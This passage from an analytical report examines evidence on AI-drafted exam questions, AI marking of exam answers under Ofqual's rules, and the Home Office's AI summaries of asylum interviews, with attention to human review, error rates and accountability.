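The doctors scored about two points lower on the 30 AI questions than on the 30 written by educators, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. Yet the average difficulty per question (64% correct for the AI questions and 70% for the educators') did not differ significantly. Because the same doctors answered both sets, there is little doubt that these 30 AI questions were harder than the educators' 30. But 30 questions per set are too few to conclude that edited AI questions are harder in general.

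The difference in discrimination is less certain. Its p-value was 0.04, above the threshold of 0.025 that applied because the trial ran two tests on the same questions. Sze and colleagues consider the result borderline but meaningful because the other measures differ in the same direction, but those measures overlap with discrimination and so give it less support than they seem to. Reliability, which indicates how consistently a set of questions ranks candidates, depends on how well each question discriminates. The number of questions with negative discrimination also follows from the average. If every AI question had a true discrimination of 0.09, about six would be negative by chance in a sample of 73, and six were negative in the trial. If the nine negative values in the whole trial had been spread at random across the questions, six or more would have been AI questions about 24% of the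 time.

A gap of this size would still matter to an exam body. Sze and colleagues estimate that a test would need 116 questions like the AI ones to reach a reliability of 0.70, compared with 48 like the educators'. An exam body that saved time on writing questions would have to spend some of it on extra questions, or on finding and repairing weak ones. Removing just one AI question, on ethics, raised the reliability of its set from 0.38 to 0.45.

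Sze and colleagues blame the wrong options. Five of the six AI questions with negative discrimination had at least three options that almost nobody chose. However, so did 12 of the other 24 AI questions, and the overall differences in wrong options between the two sets were not statistically significant. Another reason to suspect the options is that the AI set had more unused ones despite being harder. A harder set should have fewer, because it produces more wrong answers. Doctors who got an AI question wrong seem to have mostly chosen the same one or two options. If this is the fault, editing did not remove it, even though the editors had instructions to look for it.

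#### Why the doctors' ratings showed no difference

After each question, the doctors rated its difficulty, clarity and relevance to their daily practice. None of these ratings differed significantly between the sets. The questions the doctors rated as harder were mostly the ones fewer of them got right, which suggests they rated with care. For the AI set, the correlation between rated difficulty and the share of correct answers was −0.72.

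The doctors could not judge discrimination, which is measured by comparing many people's answers with their scores, because each doctor knew only their own answer. A doctor who confidently picks a tempting wrong option may find the question clear. Three implausible options may even make a question seem clearer, since they leave less to think about. The California panels had a similar limitation because they approved questions before anyone had tried them.

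Teachers and professional examiners may judge exam questions better than candidates do, and AQA, one of England's exam boards, has designed a study that could test this. In 2026 it gave 203 students a practice biology paper at the level of the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at about 16. The paper mixed questions written by AI with questions written by people. AQA then compared the statistics from the students' answers with teachers' judgement and a quality review by senior assessment experts. Differences between these would show which faults teachers or experts miss and which ones don't show up in the statistics.

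In the e-Assessment Association's *New AQA research examines whether AI can write high-stakes exam questions*, the association's chief executive, Patrick Coates, says the study's findings show "genuine potential" and that human expertise, quality assurance and further testing remain essential. The announcement gives no difficulty or discrimination values and no indication of whether anyone edited the AI questions, so the results can't be compared with the Singapore figures. The study marks a change in what AQA is willing to try. Tes' *AI no good for high-stakes assessment, says exam board* reports that AQA had earlier told the government it did not recommend AI for creating questions in important exams, because its research had found that AI could be inaccurate or biased.

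### A field study without human editors

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from a much larger study, in which no person edited the questions. The study covered 91 college classes in the United States and nearly 1,700 students.

OpenAI's o3-mini model read each course's syllabus and past assignments and wrote one multiple-choice question at a time. The same model, with different instructions, then acted as a judge and labelled the question good or bad. The first five questions with each label went into the instructions for the next attempt. The paper describes this as critique and revision, but the model wrote a new question with better examples to follow instead of rewriting a rejected one. Once it had 20 questions labelled good, another round of judging removed any that did not suit the course and any whose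 official answer the judge disputed. The ten hardest remaining questions became the test.

In 71 classes, 1,208 students took these tests. The comparison group was 478 students in 20 statistics classes, who took questions from a 2012 practice exam in Advanced Placement Statistics, a college-level course for American high school students. Nobody assigned the two kinds of test at random. To compare the groups, Isley and colleagues gave everyone the same test of quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester and fitted a standard statistical model to all the answers:

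Probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

In this model, θ is the student's ability, measured in standard deviations from the average. β is the question's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The average AI question had an α of 1.3 and a β of −0.45. A student of average ability has a 64% chance of answering such a question correctly, compared with 87% for a student one standard deviation above average and 33% for a student one standard deviation below. These α values can't be compared directly with the correlations in Singapore because they are on a different scale.

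The experts' questions had an average discrimination (α) of 1.2. The estimated difference was 0.09 in favour of the AI questions (95% interval −0.09 to 0.25), so the two sets discriminated about equally well. The AI questions were considerably easier, even though the procedure had picked the hardest ones. Students got about 60% of them right, compared with 39% of the experts' questions.

#### What this implies for high-stakes exams

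The study is good evidence that a model can write useful classroom tests for courses that have no question bank of their own. It also suggests that AI-drafted questions can distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. It is much weaker evidence for using AI drafts in licensing or school-leaving exams.

One reason is that the experts in the comparison had written their questions for a different course, and an AI model chose which ones suited each statistics class. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen questions may differ from what an expert would have written for those students. The AI questions had the advantage of being written for each class, and they covered many subjects, while the experts' questions covered only statistics.

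The analysis could also hide bad questions. The AI tests had an average of about 17 students per class, whereas each of the 24 practice-exam questions had about 200 answers. With so few answers to each AI question, the model pulls its estimates for single questions towards the overall average. It also assumes that α is positive for every question, so no question could have shown negative discrimination, the fault that removed 17 questions from scoring in California and appeared in six of the edited AI questions in Singapore. The averages may well be right, but some of the AI questions could still have been faulty.

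One such question matters little in a classroom quiz, but examiners have to justify every question they score in a high-stakes exam, because a single point can decide whether somebody passes. The exam also needs to be most precise near the pass mark. The AI tests in the field study were most precise for students slightly below average, and beyond about 0.75 standard deviations above average they were no more precise than the experts' questions. Whether this matters for an exam depends on where its pass mark is. The students also had less reason to try than exam candidates would, since instructors could set the tests as homework.

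Unedited questions did competitively here, while edited ones apparently did worse in Singapore. The subjects, models and statistics all differed, so any explanation is a guess, but a plausible one is selection. The field study's procedure generated more questions than it needed and kept ten. In Singapore, ChatGPT wrote 30 questions, one per topic, and the editors repaired what they had. Editing preserves a question's basic idea, so tidying the wording and correcting the medicine may not help if that idea is weak.

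Isley and colleagues cite two earlier trials with conflicting results. In a test of 36 students of English, ChatGPT's questions were slightly worse than people's at separating stronger students from weaker ones. In a study of algebra questions with 207 participants, ChatGPT's were slightly better.

### What editors change, and how much

The University of Auckland uses a diagnostic English test to find new students who need language support. In a trial there, Microsoft Copilot wrote a new reading passage with questions, and the researchers changed only the formatting, so the trial shows what an editor would have had to fix. Five language specialists thought well of the passage but disagreed about the questions. They criticised a vocabulary question for not properly explaining the word "aesthetic", two questions for being too simple, and another for not testing both of the skills it was meant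 to. Some thought students could answer one of the two simple questions without reading the passage.

When 132 students took the test, their answers were consistent, with a reliability of 0.86, but several questions were too easy for them. Of the 49 who had taken the official test in the previous six months, 31 reached a higher band on the AI version and two a lower one. Their English may have improved since the official test. If it had not, an unedited test would have missed students who needed help, despite its high reliability. An editor also could not have relied on recognising the AI's style. When the same specialists looked at a mixture of AI and human questions on an existing passage, none recognised more than five of the ten AI ones.

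The faults were more basic in a test by the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), an exam body. The testing software company Surpass built the tool, Surpass Copilot, and the version tested wrote only the wrong answer options for questions that people supplied. The SQA's *Evaluating the effectiveness of Surpass Copilot* reports that two subject experts gave it questions from past papers. On a five-point scale, the physics expert rated the tool 1 and the English expert rated it 2.

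The physics expert documented ten questions. The tool proposed nothing usable for four of them and produced no options at all for a fifth. One question asked candidates to identify a fermion, a member of the class of particles that includes electrons. The tool offered the electron, the proton and the neutron as wrong options, but all three are fermions, so the question would have had four right answers. In other cases the options were usable, but the tool's explanation of why they were wrong was false. An editor could have left those options unchanged, giving an edit rate of zero, and still passed a false explanation to the next reviewer.

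The system saved neither the prompts nor the explanations, so the next reviewer might never have seen them, and the SQA experts had to take screenshots. The experts expected the tool to increase the time people spent reviewing and rewriting questions, but this was a judgement, and the report gives no timings. Surpass was already working on a more capable second version, so the findings may not apply to its current product.

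Keeping a record of human edits is not difficult on a small scale. *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation* (Burke, 2025) describes how an instructor at Franklin University Switzerland used ChatGPT to make parallel versions of exams for two business courses, and kept the prompts, outputs and human edits. Some edits corrected content where ChatGPT had suggested vague time periods when the question needed exact dates, or thresholds so strict that no data met them. An exam body with such a record could calculate the edit rate for every question and see which kinds of draft repeatedly needed correction.

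Few published figures show how much editing AI drafts need. None of the Singapore, Auckland or SQA trials reports an edit rate, a review time, or how many drafts editors accepted unchanged, revised or rejected. The field study had no editors. Much of the literature doesn't test questions on candidates at all. Isley and colleagues cite a review of 60 papers on writing questions with language models, and most of those papers had not examined the questions' statistics.

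Steighner (2026), a director at Surpass, says in *Is AI the answer?* that a company case study found that questions written with AI needed fewer edits than questions written without it. She promises to share the case study later but gives no numbers, and she doesn't say how the company counted edits, how many questions it compared or who edited them. The claim is unverified, though not implausible. As Steighner points out, first drafts by human experts also need a great deal of work, and many look nothing like the question that finally appears in an exam. Any fair figure for the editing AI drafts need has to be compared with the figure for human drafts.

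To show that the AI drafts were better, Surpass would need to publish discrimination values for both sets of questions along with the number of edits. Even a reliable count of edits would not be enough, because editors also make few changes when they miss faults.

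## Marking exam answers in England

An editor can fix a weak exam question by rewriting one of its options, but if a model gives an essay 6 out of 10, the only way to find out whether 6 is right is to read the essay and mark it again. Changing the 6 to a 7 takes a second, so nearly all the work is review, and the edit rate means little here. Checking every mark properly takes about as long as marking without AI, and the exam board pays for the AI as well. Any saving in marking time therefore has to come from answers that nobody re-marks.

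### What Ofqual allows

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) later explained that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marks unfair. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, points out in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking, so a program cannot be one. Gateway also applies the ban on AI as sole marker to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

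The rule allows some automatic marking. Ofqual does not count a system as AI if human experts set its marking rules and it cannot go beyond them. In a multiple-choice paper, examiners use their judgement when they write the questions and the answer key, and a machine can then apply the key. Much of the judgement in marking an essay comes when somebody reads it.

Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, repeats that using AI as the sole marker does not comply, and encourages exam boards to explore using AI to check the quality of human marking. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marks in high-stakes exams, given the right safeguards, but wants evidence specific to the qualification, little of which exists yet. She leaves open how much human involvement is enough for accountability, calling it "a key regulatory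 question". The scope of the ban is also slightly unclear, because most of the paper refers to a "sole" marker, but one passage says that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. That wording could rule out some designs in which AI marks first and people check.

Ofqual has announced no change to the rule since then. It replaced its 2024 policy paper on July 16, 2026, but said that its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) quotes the chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, as saying in a speech prepared for that summer's Festival of Education that AI is "not actually as good as you might think" at marking.

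### A person marks and AI flags doubtful marks

In the design closest to what Ofqual encourages, an examiner marks each answer without seeing any AI mark. An AI system marks it separately, and if the two marks differ by more than a set amount, a second examiner reads the answer. This can catch slips, such as an overlooked paragraph. It can also identify a consistently harsh examiner, whom the board can then retrain. Bauckham told MPs in January that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*.

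Exam boards would benefit from help with marking because they have a few weeks to mark everything and lack the resources to mark it all twice. A second examiner therefore rarely sees an answer unless the board picks it for a quality check or investigates after a challenge to the result.

The design misses any error that the examiner and the AI both make, and any difference between their marks that is too small to trigger a flag. A board that sets a lower threshold will catch more errors but pay for more second readings. Williamson adds that the second examiner must be confident enough to weigh the AI's mark against a colleague's, and that the board must check whether some groups of students are flagged more often, for instance because of how they use language. The design improves marking but doesn't make it cheaper, because a person still judges every answer.

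### AI marks and a person marks everything again

If AI marks first and an examiner then re-marks every answer, she can in principle catch every AI error she would recognise. In practice, how many she catches depends largely on whether she sees the AI's mark beforehand. If the AI suggests 6 for an essay, she may give it 6 when she would otherwise have given it 8. People may also be worse at checking marks than at marking, especially when most of the marks are right and the procedure lets them skip the thinking that marking requires.

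Hiding the AI's mark until the examiner has finished prevents it from influencing hers. But she then marks the answer herself and the AI provides a second opinion, which is the flagging design in a different order. Williamson sees no efficiency gain in reviewing every response, though she thinks exam boards could learn a great deal about AI marking from the resulting data.

An examiner exercises judgement by re-marking an answer, but not by approving a column of AI marks without reading the answers. Williamson cites a legal argument that in the second case the AI is the decision-maker, despite the human approval. City & Guilds, another awarding body, tells assessors in *Using AI with confidence* that they remain fully accountable for their marks even when they use AI tools. This gives assessors a reason to check the AI's marks, but they also need the time to do it.

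### A person re-marks a sample

Suppose an AI system marks 100,000 answers, each with one correct mark, and gets 5% of them (5,000) wrong. If examiners then re-mark a random 10% of the answers without making any mistakes, they will correct 500 wrong marks on average and leave the other 4,500 in place. Whatever the AI's error rate, a random 10% re-mark leaves about 90% of the wrong marks uncorrected.

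The sample is much better at measuring the error rate. If examiners find 500 wrong marks in a sample of 10,000, the board can estimate that 5% of all marks are wrong, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The table shows what perfect examiners would achieve on average with samples of different sizes.

| Answers re-marked | Margin of error (95%) | Wrong marks corrected | Wrong marks left |
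|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.3 points | 50 | 4,950 |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | 500 | 4,500 |
| 50,000 | ±0.1 points | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 100,000 | none | 5,000 | 0 |

Re-marking a thousand answers gives a fair estimate of the error rate but corrects only 1% of the errors. Real examiners would miss some errors. If automation bias meant they caught only 70%, the 10% sample would correct 350 marks instead of 500, and the board would estimate the error rate at 3.5% instead of 5%.

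Exam boards in England would need such estimates for every exam. They write new questions for each session and almost never pretest them, so an AI system that marked last summer's questions well has not been tested on this summer's. The evidence is easier to gather for exams that reuse the same kinds of task, such as English-language tests. One of these, TOEFL, has long used automated essay scoring.

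Errors found in a sample can help the board find others if they have a common cause. If the 500 wrong marks all went to pupils who wrote a chemical symbol where the mark scheme had the element's name, the board could search for every such answer and have examiners re-mark them. Williamson asks what a board should do when it finds a wrong mark and cannot explain it. It may have to re-mark everything, which would eliminate the saving. Re-marking only some of the answers raises a problem of fairness, because people would judge some candidates and AI would judge others, in effect using slightly different criteria unless the answers are simply right or wrong.

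Another option is to re-mark the answers the AI is least sure about. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of responses, and passed low-confidence ones to people. The association promotes technology in assessment and does not name the project. If the least certain 10% of the 100,000 answers contained half of the wrong marks, examiners would correct 2,500 marks, compared with 500 for the same work in the random sample. They would miss the other 2,500 because the AI was confident about them, and confidence scores from language models are often unreliable. The board would also still need a small random sample to estimate how many marks are wrong overall, because the flagged answers were chosen for being doubtful.

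Under either method, a person has judged 10,000 answers and AI alone has marked 90,000. On a plain reading of Ofqual's rule, those 90,000 marks do not comply. A board could make the checking sound more thorough by counting candidates instead of answers. If each candidate gave 20 answers and examiners re-marked a random 10% of all answers, about 88% of candidates would have at least one answer re-marked. On average, though, a person would have judged only two answers per candidate.

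### People watch only the statistics

The cheapest arrangement is for specialists to monitor figures such as each question's average mark, the spread of marks, and how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. They would notice if an AI system suddenly gave everyone zero on one question, or if marks shifted after the supplier updated the model. They could also compare the marks of different groups of students, but would need human marks to tell whether a gap came from the AI or from the answers.

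These figures can look normal while thousands of marks are wrong. If half of the 5,000 wrong marks are one mark too high and half are one mark too low, the average stays the same. An odd figure is also harder to recognise for a new question than for one with a record from earlier exams. Nobody has judged any particular candidate's mark, except arguably the people who wrote the mark scheme. Williamson asks whether this kind of monitoring could count as human review but does not settle the question.

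The first person to judge an answer might then be the examiner who reviews a challenged mark. Students in England can ask for a review of their marking, and Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) warns that explanations for AI marks may be unreliable or unavailable. A language model can produce a fluent justification for a mark that doesn't reflect how it arrived at that mark. It may also mark the same answer differently on another run. The edit record would have to contain at least the original AI mark, the model version, any human mark, and whether the examiner saw the AI mark before giving their own.

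### Why agreement with examiners is not enough

Developers usually test AI marking by comparing it with human marks. But human marks vary too, and an essay may have a range of defensible marks. Because somebody has to decide, exam boards often treat the principal examiner's mark as definitive.

Even when each answer has one right mark, agreement with examiners can be a misleading measure of an AI system's accuracy. If examiners were right 90% of the time, a system that was always right would agree with them on 90% of answers, while a less accurate one that copied all their marks, including the wrong ones, would agree on 100%.

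When two examiners disagree, it is usually partly because of their individual quirks. An AI system may differ from all examiners in the same direction, for example by penalising spelling more heavily, and the same pupils would then lose marks every time. A system may also give accurate marks for a bad reason, such as an essay's length. Longer essays tend to be better, so a system that rewards length may agree well with examiners until pupils learn to pad their answers.

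Williamson therefore wants evidence on what the marks reward, whether they are fair to different groups, and how AI marking would change what students do. She cites a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was better at predicting an essay writer's ethnicity than the essay's score. Newer models may well mark more accurately, but a board would need to test them for the same fault, because a higher agreement rate alone would not rule it out.

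### Errors in one company's system

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, has published an account of the errors its AI makes. It uses comparative judgement, in which a judge decides which of two pieces of writing is better and software turns many such decisions into scores. No More Marking's *What do you prefer* recommends that teachers make 10% of the decisions and AI the other 90%. The company says that people still see every piece twice, which implies about 20 comparisons per piece. Neither of those two teachers sets the pupil's mark, because the software calculates it from all the comparisons.

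No More Marking reports in *What to do if you spot an AI error* that its AI's most common error is misreading a pupil's handwriting, before any judging begins. The AI sometimes transcribes the writing into better text than the pupil wrote, so the pupil scores too high. This happens more with younger children, and the company does not use AI to judge the writing of Year 1 pupils, who are five or six. The company, which is describing its own product, claims that the AI makes far fewer errors than people do, but it gives no rate for these transcription errors. The problem would be relevant to national exams too, because most candidates still write by hand. A checker would have to go back to the handwriting to catch such an error, because the judgement would look correct from the transcription alone.

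The AI can also make the wrong choice, for instance when a pupil has written a few lines instead of an essay. No More Marking reports that its AI agrees with the human judge 80–85% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The company considers most of the remaining disagreements small and legitimate. About 0.5–1% are larger, and the company attributes most of those to human error but does not explain how it established who was wrong.

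To find errors, schools review a list of the largest disagreements between people and AI, and a statistic that flags pieces on which the judges were inconsistent. No More Marking says that all AI errors should raise this flag, but that is doubtful for bad transcriptions. If the AI makes 18 of a piece's 20 comparisons from the same transcription, and it makes the writing look better than it is, those 18 will tend to agree with one another. The flag may then depend on the two comparisons made by teachers, who may not disagree with the AI either if they compared the piece with much weaker or much stronger ones.

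For large national assessments, the company tries to find and fix errors before it releases results, but it tells schools that set their own tasks to check for errors themselves. A teacher who finds a clear error deletes the wrong decisions and has the pupil's work judged again. This corrects the score, but an exam board using this method would need to keep a copy of the deleted decisions so that it could later show a candidate what the AI got wrong and who changed it.

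## Summaries of asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

The Home Office doesn't tell people who claim asylum in the UK that AI has summarised their interview, so they can't ask for a review of the summary, as students in England can for a mark they doubt. The summaries went into regular use in April 2026. The main evidence that they are safe comes from a 2024 pilot, in which specialists removed the faulty summaries before any caseworker could read them. In their answers to Parliament, ministers have not said that anyone still does this.

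### Where the summary enters the decision

To decide whether an asylum applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country, a caseworker must consider what the applicant said at interview and the conditions in that country. The Home Office has an AI tool for each. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the interview transcript, and Asylum Policy Search is a chat program that finds and summarises official notes on the country. Both use GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing published by SOAS University of London. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools.

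The caseworker gets the summary after the interview, to learn the case or refresh her memory of it. She is then supposed to read the transcript and the other evidence before she writes the decision. The summary can influence what she looks for, although it doesn't recommend an outcome. If an applicant mentions an arrest once in 50 pages and the summary omits it, the caseworker has to notice it herself. The model can also add things the applicant never said, because it writes new text instead of marking passages in the transcript.

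The pilot version of the tool gave no page references, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could revisit that decision.

### What the 2024 pilot measured

The Home Office ran the pilot in two asylum units that were available to take part. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers had summaries (the test group) and 15 did not (the comparison group). In September and October, the groups had 45 and 15 caseworkers. The caseworkers logged their own figures for 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group.

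Both groups worked in the same offices over the same weeks, which makes the comparison fairer, but the Home Office does not report how it divided the staff or whether the groups had similar cases. It does report similar cases for the policy search tool, which it tested in two other units. With only 15 people in each comparison group, a few slow readers or long transcripts could explain part of any difference.

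Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. These figures imply that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Some caseworkers said they had saved very little time because the summaries had no references.

It is unclear how the summaries saved 23 minutes, since caseworkers are supposed to read all the evidence with or without a summary. The summary may have spared them a second reading when they returned to a case, which would be harmless, but it may also have led them to skim passages that it left out. The logs recorded how long caseworkers took but not how closely they read.

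The finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries almost certainly comes from the survey after the first phase, which 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered, so it represents six people. The Home Office left out the second survey, which drew only six replies. Of the 26, about 20 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 17 would have continued to use the tool, but only 11 thought it gave the right amount of information. *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, an article on the news site Context, misreported that last result as the share who said they got the correct information.

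Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and their doubts don't show how many summaries were wrong. They may have lacked confidence because they couldn't trace a statement to the transcript. But specialists had already approved the summaries they doubted.

### The specialists' check and the time it took

The Home Office does not report how many summaries it produced for the pilot, how the technical specialists checked them, or what was wrong with the 9% they removed. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion written by barristers, points out that nobody outside the department can tell whether the model had invented facts or merely summarised badly.

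The 23-minute saving is the difference between two groups of caseworkers. It does not include the time specialists spent on this check, for which the evaluation gives no figure. The Home Office as a whole therefore saved less than that, and may have saved no time at all.

If the specialists check 100 summaries and remove nine, caseworkers save 23 minutes on each of the other 91, or 2,093 minutes in total. If the specialists spend more than about 21 minutes on each of the 100, the check takes more time than the caseworkers save. The comparison group needed about 72 minutes to review a transcript, so comparing a summary with the whole transcript in 21 minutes would be hard. A quicker check would preserve more of the saving but would probably miss more errors, especially omissions.

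If the check continues in regular use, the time it takes must be subtracted from the 23 minutes saved. If it has stopped, caseworkers may save the full 23 minutes, but the pilot's finding on decision quality no longer applies because the pilot included the check as an extra safeguard. The Home Office acknowledges that a proper assessment of value for money would need a larger sample and the full costs of deployment.

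### Why the finding on decision quality covers only screened summaries

To see whether the summaries affected decisions, reviewers assessed a sample from each group and recorded the results in Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. They upheld a similar proportion of decisions in each group, and none of their reasons for faulting a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality".

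That claim is too strong, partly because the Home Office does not give the sample size. If reviewers had assessed 50 decisions from each group and upheld about 60%, a gap smaller than about 19 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. An effect that small could still have harmed many applicants.

The larger problem is that the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause harm. The effect depends on their catch rate (the share of faulty summaries they removed), which nobody measured. The table shows what caseworkers would have seen at three possible catch rates, assuming that every summary the specialists removed was faulty.

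| Specialists' catch rate | Faulty summaries among all produced | Faulty summaries among those caseworkers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 12% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 18% | 9.9% |

Without screening, the middle column gives the percentage of summaries reaching caseworkers that would be faulty. If the specialists caught 90% of faulty summaries, ending the check would expose caseworkers to about nine times as many as in the pilot. If they caught 50%, the number would less than double, but the pilot would have been much less safe than it seemed. The pilot is therefore weaker evidence about unscreened summaries if the specialists were good at catching faulty ones.

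If 90% of faulty summaries were caught, only about four would have remained among the 334 cases in the test group, even if every case had a summary. A sample of decisions might have included none of the four, and would have had too few errors to show whether caseworkers notice them.

None of the 11 caseworkers the Home Office interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people affected by automation bias may not be aware of it. These caseworkers had also only used summaries that somebody had already checked. If that taught them that the summaries were reliable, they might later check unscreened ones less carefully.

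The Home Office had good reason to screen the summaries, since a mistake could send a real applicant back to danger. But it could also have tested unscreened summaries on closed cases. Researchers could have given caseworkers old transcripts with summaries that contained known errors, then counted how many errors they caught. This would have measured the safeguard that the Home Office now relies on without putting any applicant at risk.

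### Whether anyone checks the summaries now

In April 2026, as the Home Office prepared to introduce the summaries, members of Parliament asked how it controlled their quality. The minister Alex Norris answered several of these questions in writing. The first reply, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), dealt with instructions for caseworkers. He said that caseworkers had been trained on the policy search tool but that there was no standard operating procedure for it. He mentioned no procedure or guidance for the summaries. A week later, asked about error rates, Norris repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%.

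Another question was what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied on April 28 that the tool cannot decide a claim, that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and that regular quality checks examine whether they considered every document. He did not mention any check of the summaries before caseworkers use them. For the policy search tool, experts were still running tests, and caseworkers could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The Home Office was still setting out a similar approach for the summarisation tool, which had gone into operation the day before his reply.

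The specialists' check may therefore have ended with the pilot. Norris did not say that it had, but he would have had good reason to mention it if it were continuing. An inbox is a weaker safeguard because it collects only errors caseworkers notice, and only after they have read the faulty summary.

The tool summarises the interview and does not decide the claim, but a caseworker can still rely too much on the summary. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, told Context in 2025 that there are still risks if the person deciding has inaccurate information. Alsherif and Deen say caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript, which is different from only reading the transcript. A caseworker who reads the summary first and then reads the transcript quickly has met the requirement Norris described, but she may still miss a fact that the summary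 left out.

#### The quality checks behind the safeguard

The quality checks that Norris mentioned had serious weaknesses shortly before the tool went into use. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that none of the core asylum units met the target of 75% of decisions receiving one of the top two quality scores. His inspectors calculated that 54% did so in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two.

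Technical specialists in the asylum units assess caseworkers' decisions, and senior caseworkers are supposed to check those assessments. Some units skipped these checks. Of the assessments that were checked, only 38% were satisfactory. If the specialists who screened the pilot's summaries came from the same group, this is a reason to doubt that they caught nearly all the errors. But the Home Office does not say who the screeners were, and comparing a summary with a transcript is a narrower task than judging a whole decision.

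Caseworkers also have reasons to hurry. In the inspectors' survey, about 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers put quantity before quality. The Home Office had raised productivity targets in July 2025, and caseworkers who left typically did so after about 11 months. Caseworkers may therefore be tempted to rely on a short summary that seems complete.

These findings can also support using the tool. In August and September 2025, before the summaries were in regular use, a central team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and judged that 37 lacked sufficient evidence. A good summary might help an inexperienced caseworker find a fact she would otherwise miss. The pilot didn't measure how often caseworkers miss or misread facts without AI, so we can't tell whether a 9% rate of faulty summaries is worse than having no summaries.

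#### What happens to a faulty summary

The pilot's specialists discarded faulty summaries. Neither the evaluation nor Norris's answers explain whether caseworkers can now edit a faulty summary, ignore it or ask for another, or whether the Home Office keeps the original.

If an applicant appeals, their lawyer can compare the decision with the interview transcript and may find that the caseworker overlooked an arrest. Without the AI summary, the lawyer can't tell whether the model left the arrest out or the caseworker missed it in the summary. An edit record with the original summary, any corrections and the model version would show which happened.

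The caseworker is responsible for the asylum decision, but no published procedure requires anyone to sign off the summary as accurate. In the pilot, the specialists' approval served as that sign-off. If that check has ended, the caseworker may have relied on a summary that nobody has approved.

### The dispute over the law

Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion from Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson and published it in March 2026, according to *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* by Cloisters, the barristers' chambers to which Allen and Masters belong. The opinion's firmest conclusion is that failing to tell applicants about the use of AI is "likely to be unlawful". The three lawyers argue that fairness entitles applicants to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and how, and to receive the summary.

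There is a practical as well as a legal reason to show applicants the summary. They know what they told the interviewer and have the strongest motive to find mistakes, so they would probably notice if the summary left out an arrest. However, many would need a translation, and some corrections would lead to arguments about the interview itself.

The barristers' other main arguments depend on how caseworkers use the summaries. The law requires caseworkers to consider all the material facts. A caseworker who relies on a summary instead of the transcript fails to consider relevant evidence if the summary omits such a fact. If she relies on a false statement in the summary, her decision may rest on a material error of fact. Many applicants say they are fleeing torture, and the European Convention on Human Rights requires a rigorous examination of their claims.

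The Home Office says that the tool is only an aid and that caseworkers must read everything. If they always did so carefully, most of this second group of arguments would fail. In March, the barristers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. Norris stated in April that they must read it, which answers part of the criticism. But apart from the general quality checks, he named no audit or technical measure that would show whether caseworkers do.

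The barristers also argue that public bodies must make reasonable enquiries before they act, and that this duty is heightened here. They say the Home Office should assess how accurate the tools are, whether they are biased, how they affect decisions, and whether something other than AI would save as much time. The pilot is weak evidence on the first three points because it screened out faulty summaries. The Home Office itself noted that the numbers were too small to fully test whether outcomes differed between groups of applicants. The barristers also raise a data protection concern, because an inaccurate summary is inaccurate personal data that the applicant has no chance to correct.

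The barristers called the failure to inform applicants likely unlawful, but on most other points they identified risks that depend on safeguards and caseworkers' behaviour. Alsherif and Deen overstate the opinion when they say it concludes that the tools are likely unlawful. They want the Home Office to suspend both tools immediately, but it could meet the barristers' strongest objection and keep the tool by telling applicants about it and sending them the summaries. The opinion is advice to a campaign group, based on public information, and not a court ruling.

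#### What the Home Office has disclosed

The Home Office has refused to release the prompt, the model's instructions for what to include in a summary. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the model is told to look for, say, inconsistencies in an applicant's story but not for evidence that supports it.

The Home Office has said that its equality impact assessments show that it complied with the law. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer of April 20, Tapp (2026) said that the department was updating these assessments and intended to publish them after the summarisation tool was in full operation, but that it had not decided whether to publish its data protection assessments. In June, Alsherif and Deen reported that the Home Office had published neither kind of assessment and that the tools were missing from the government's public register of algorithms.

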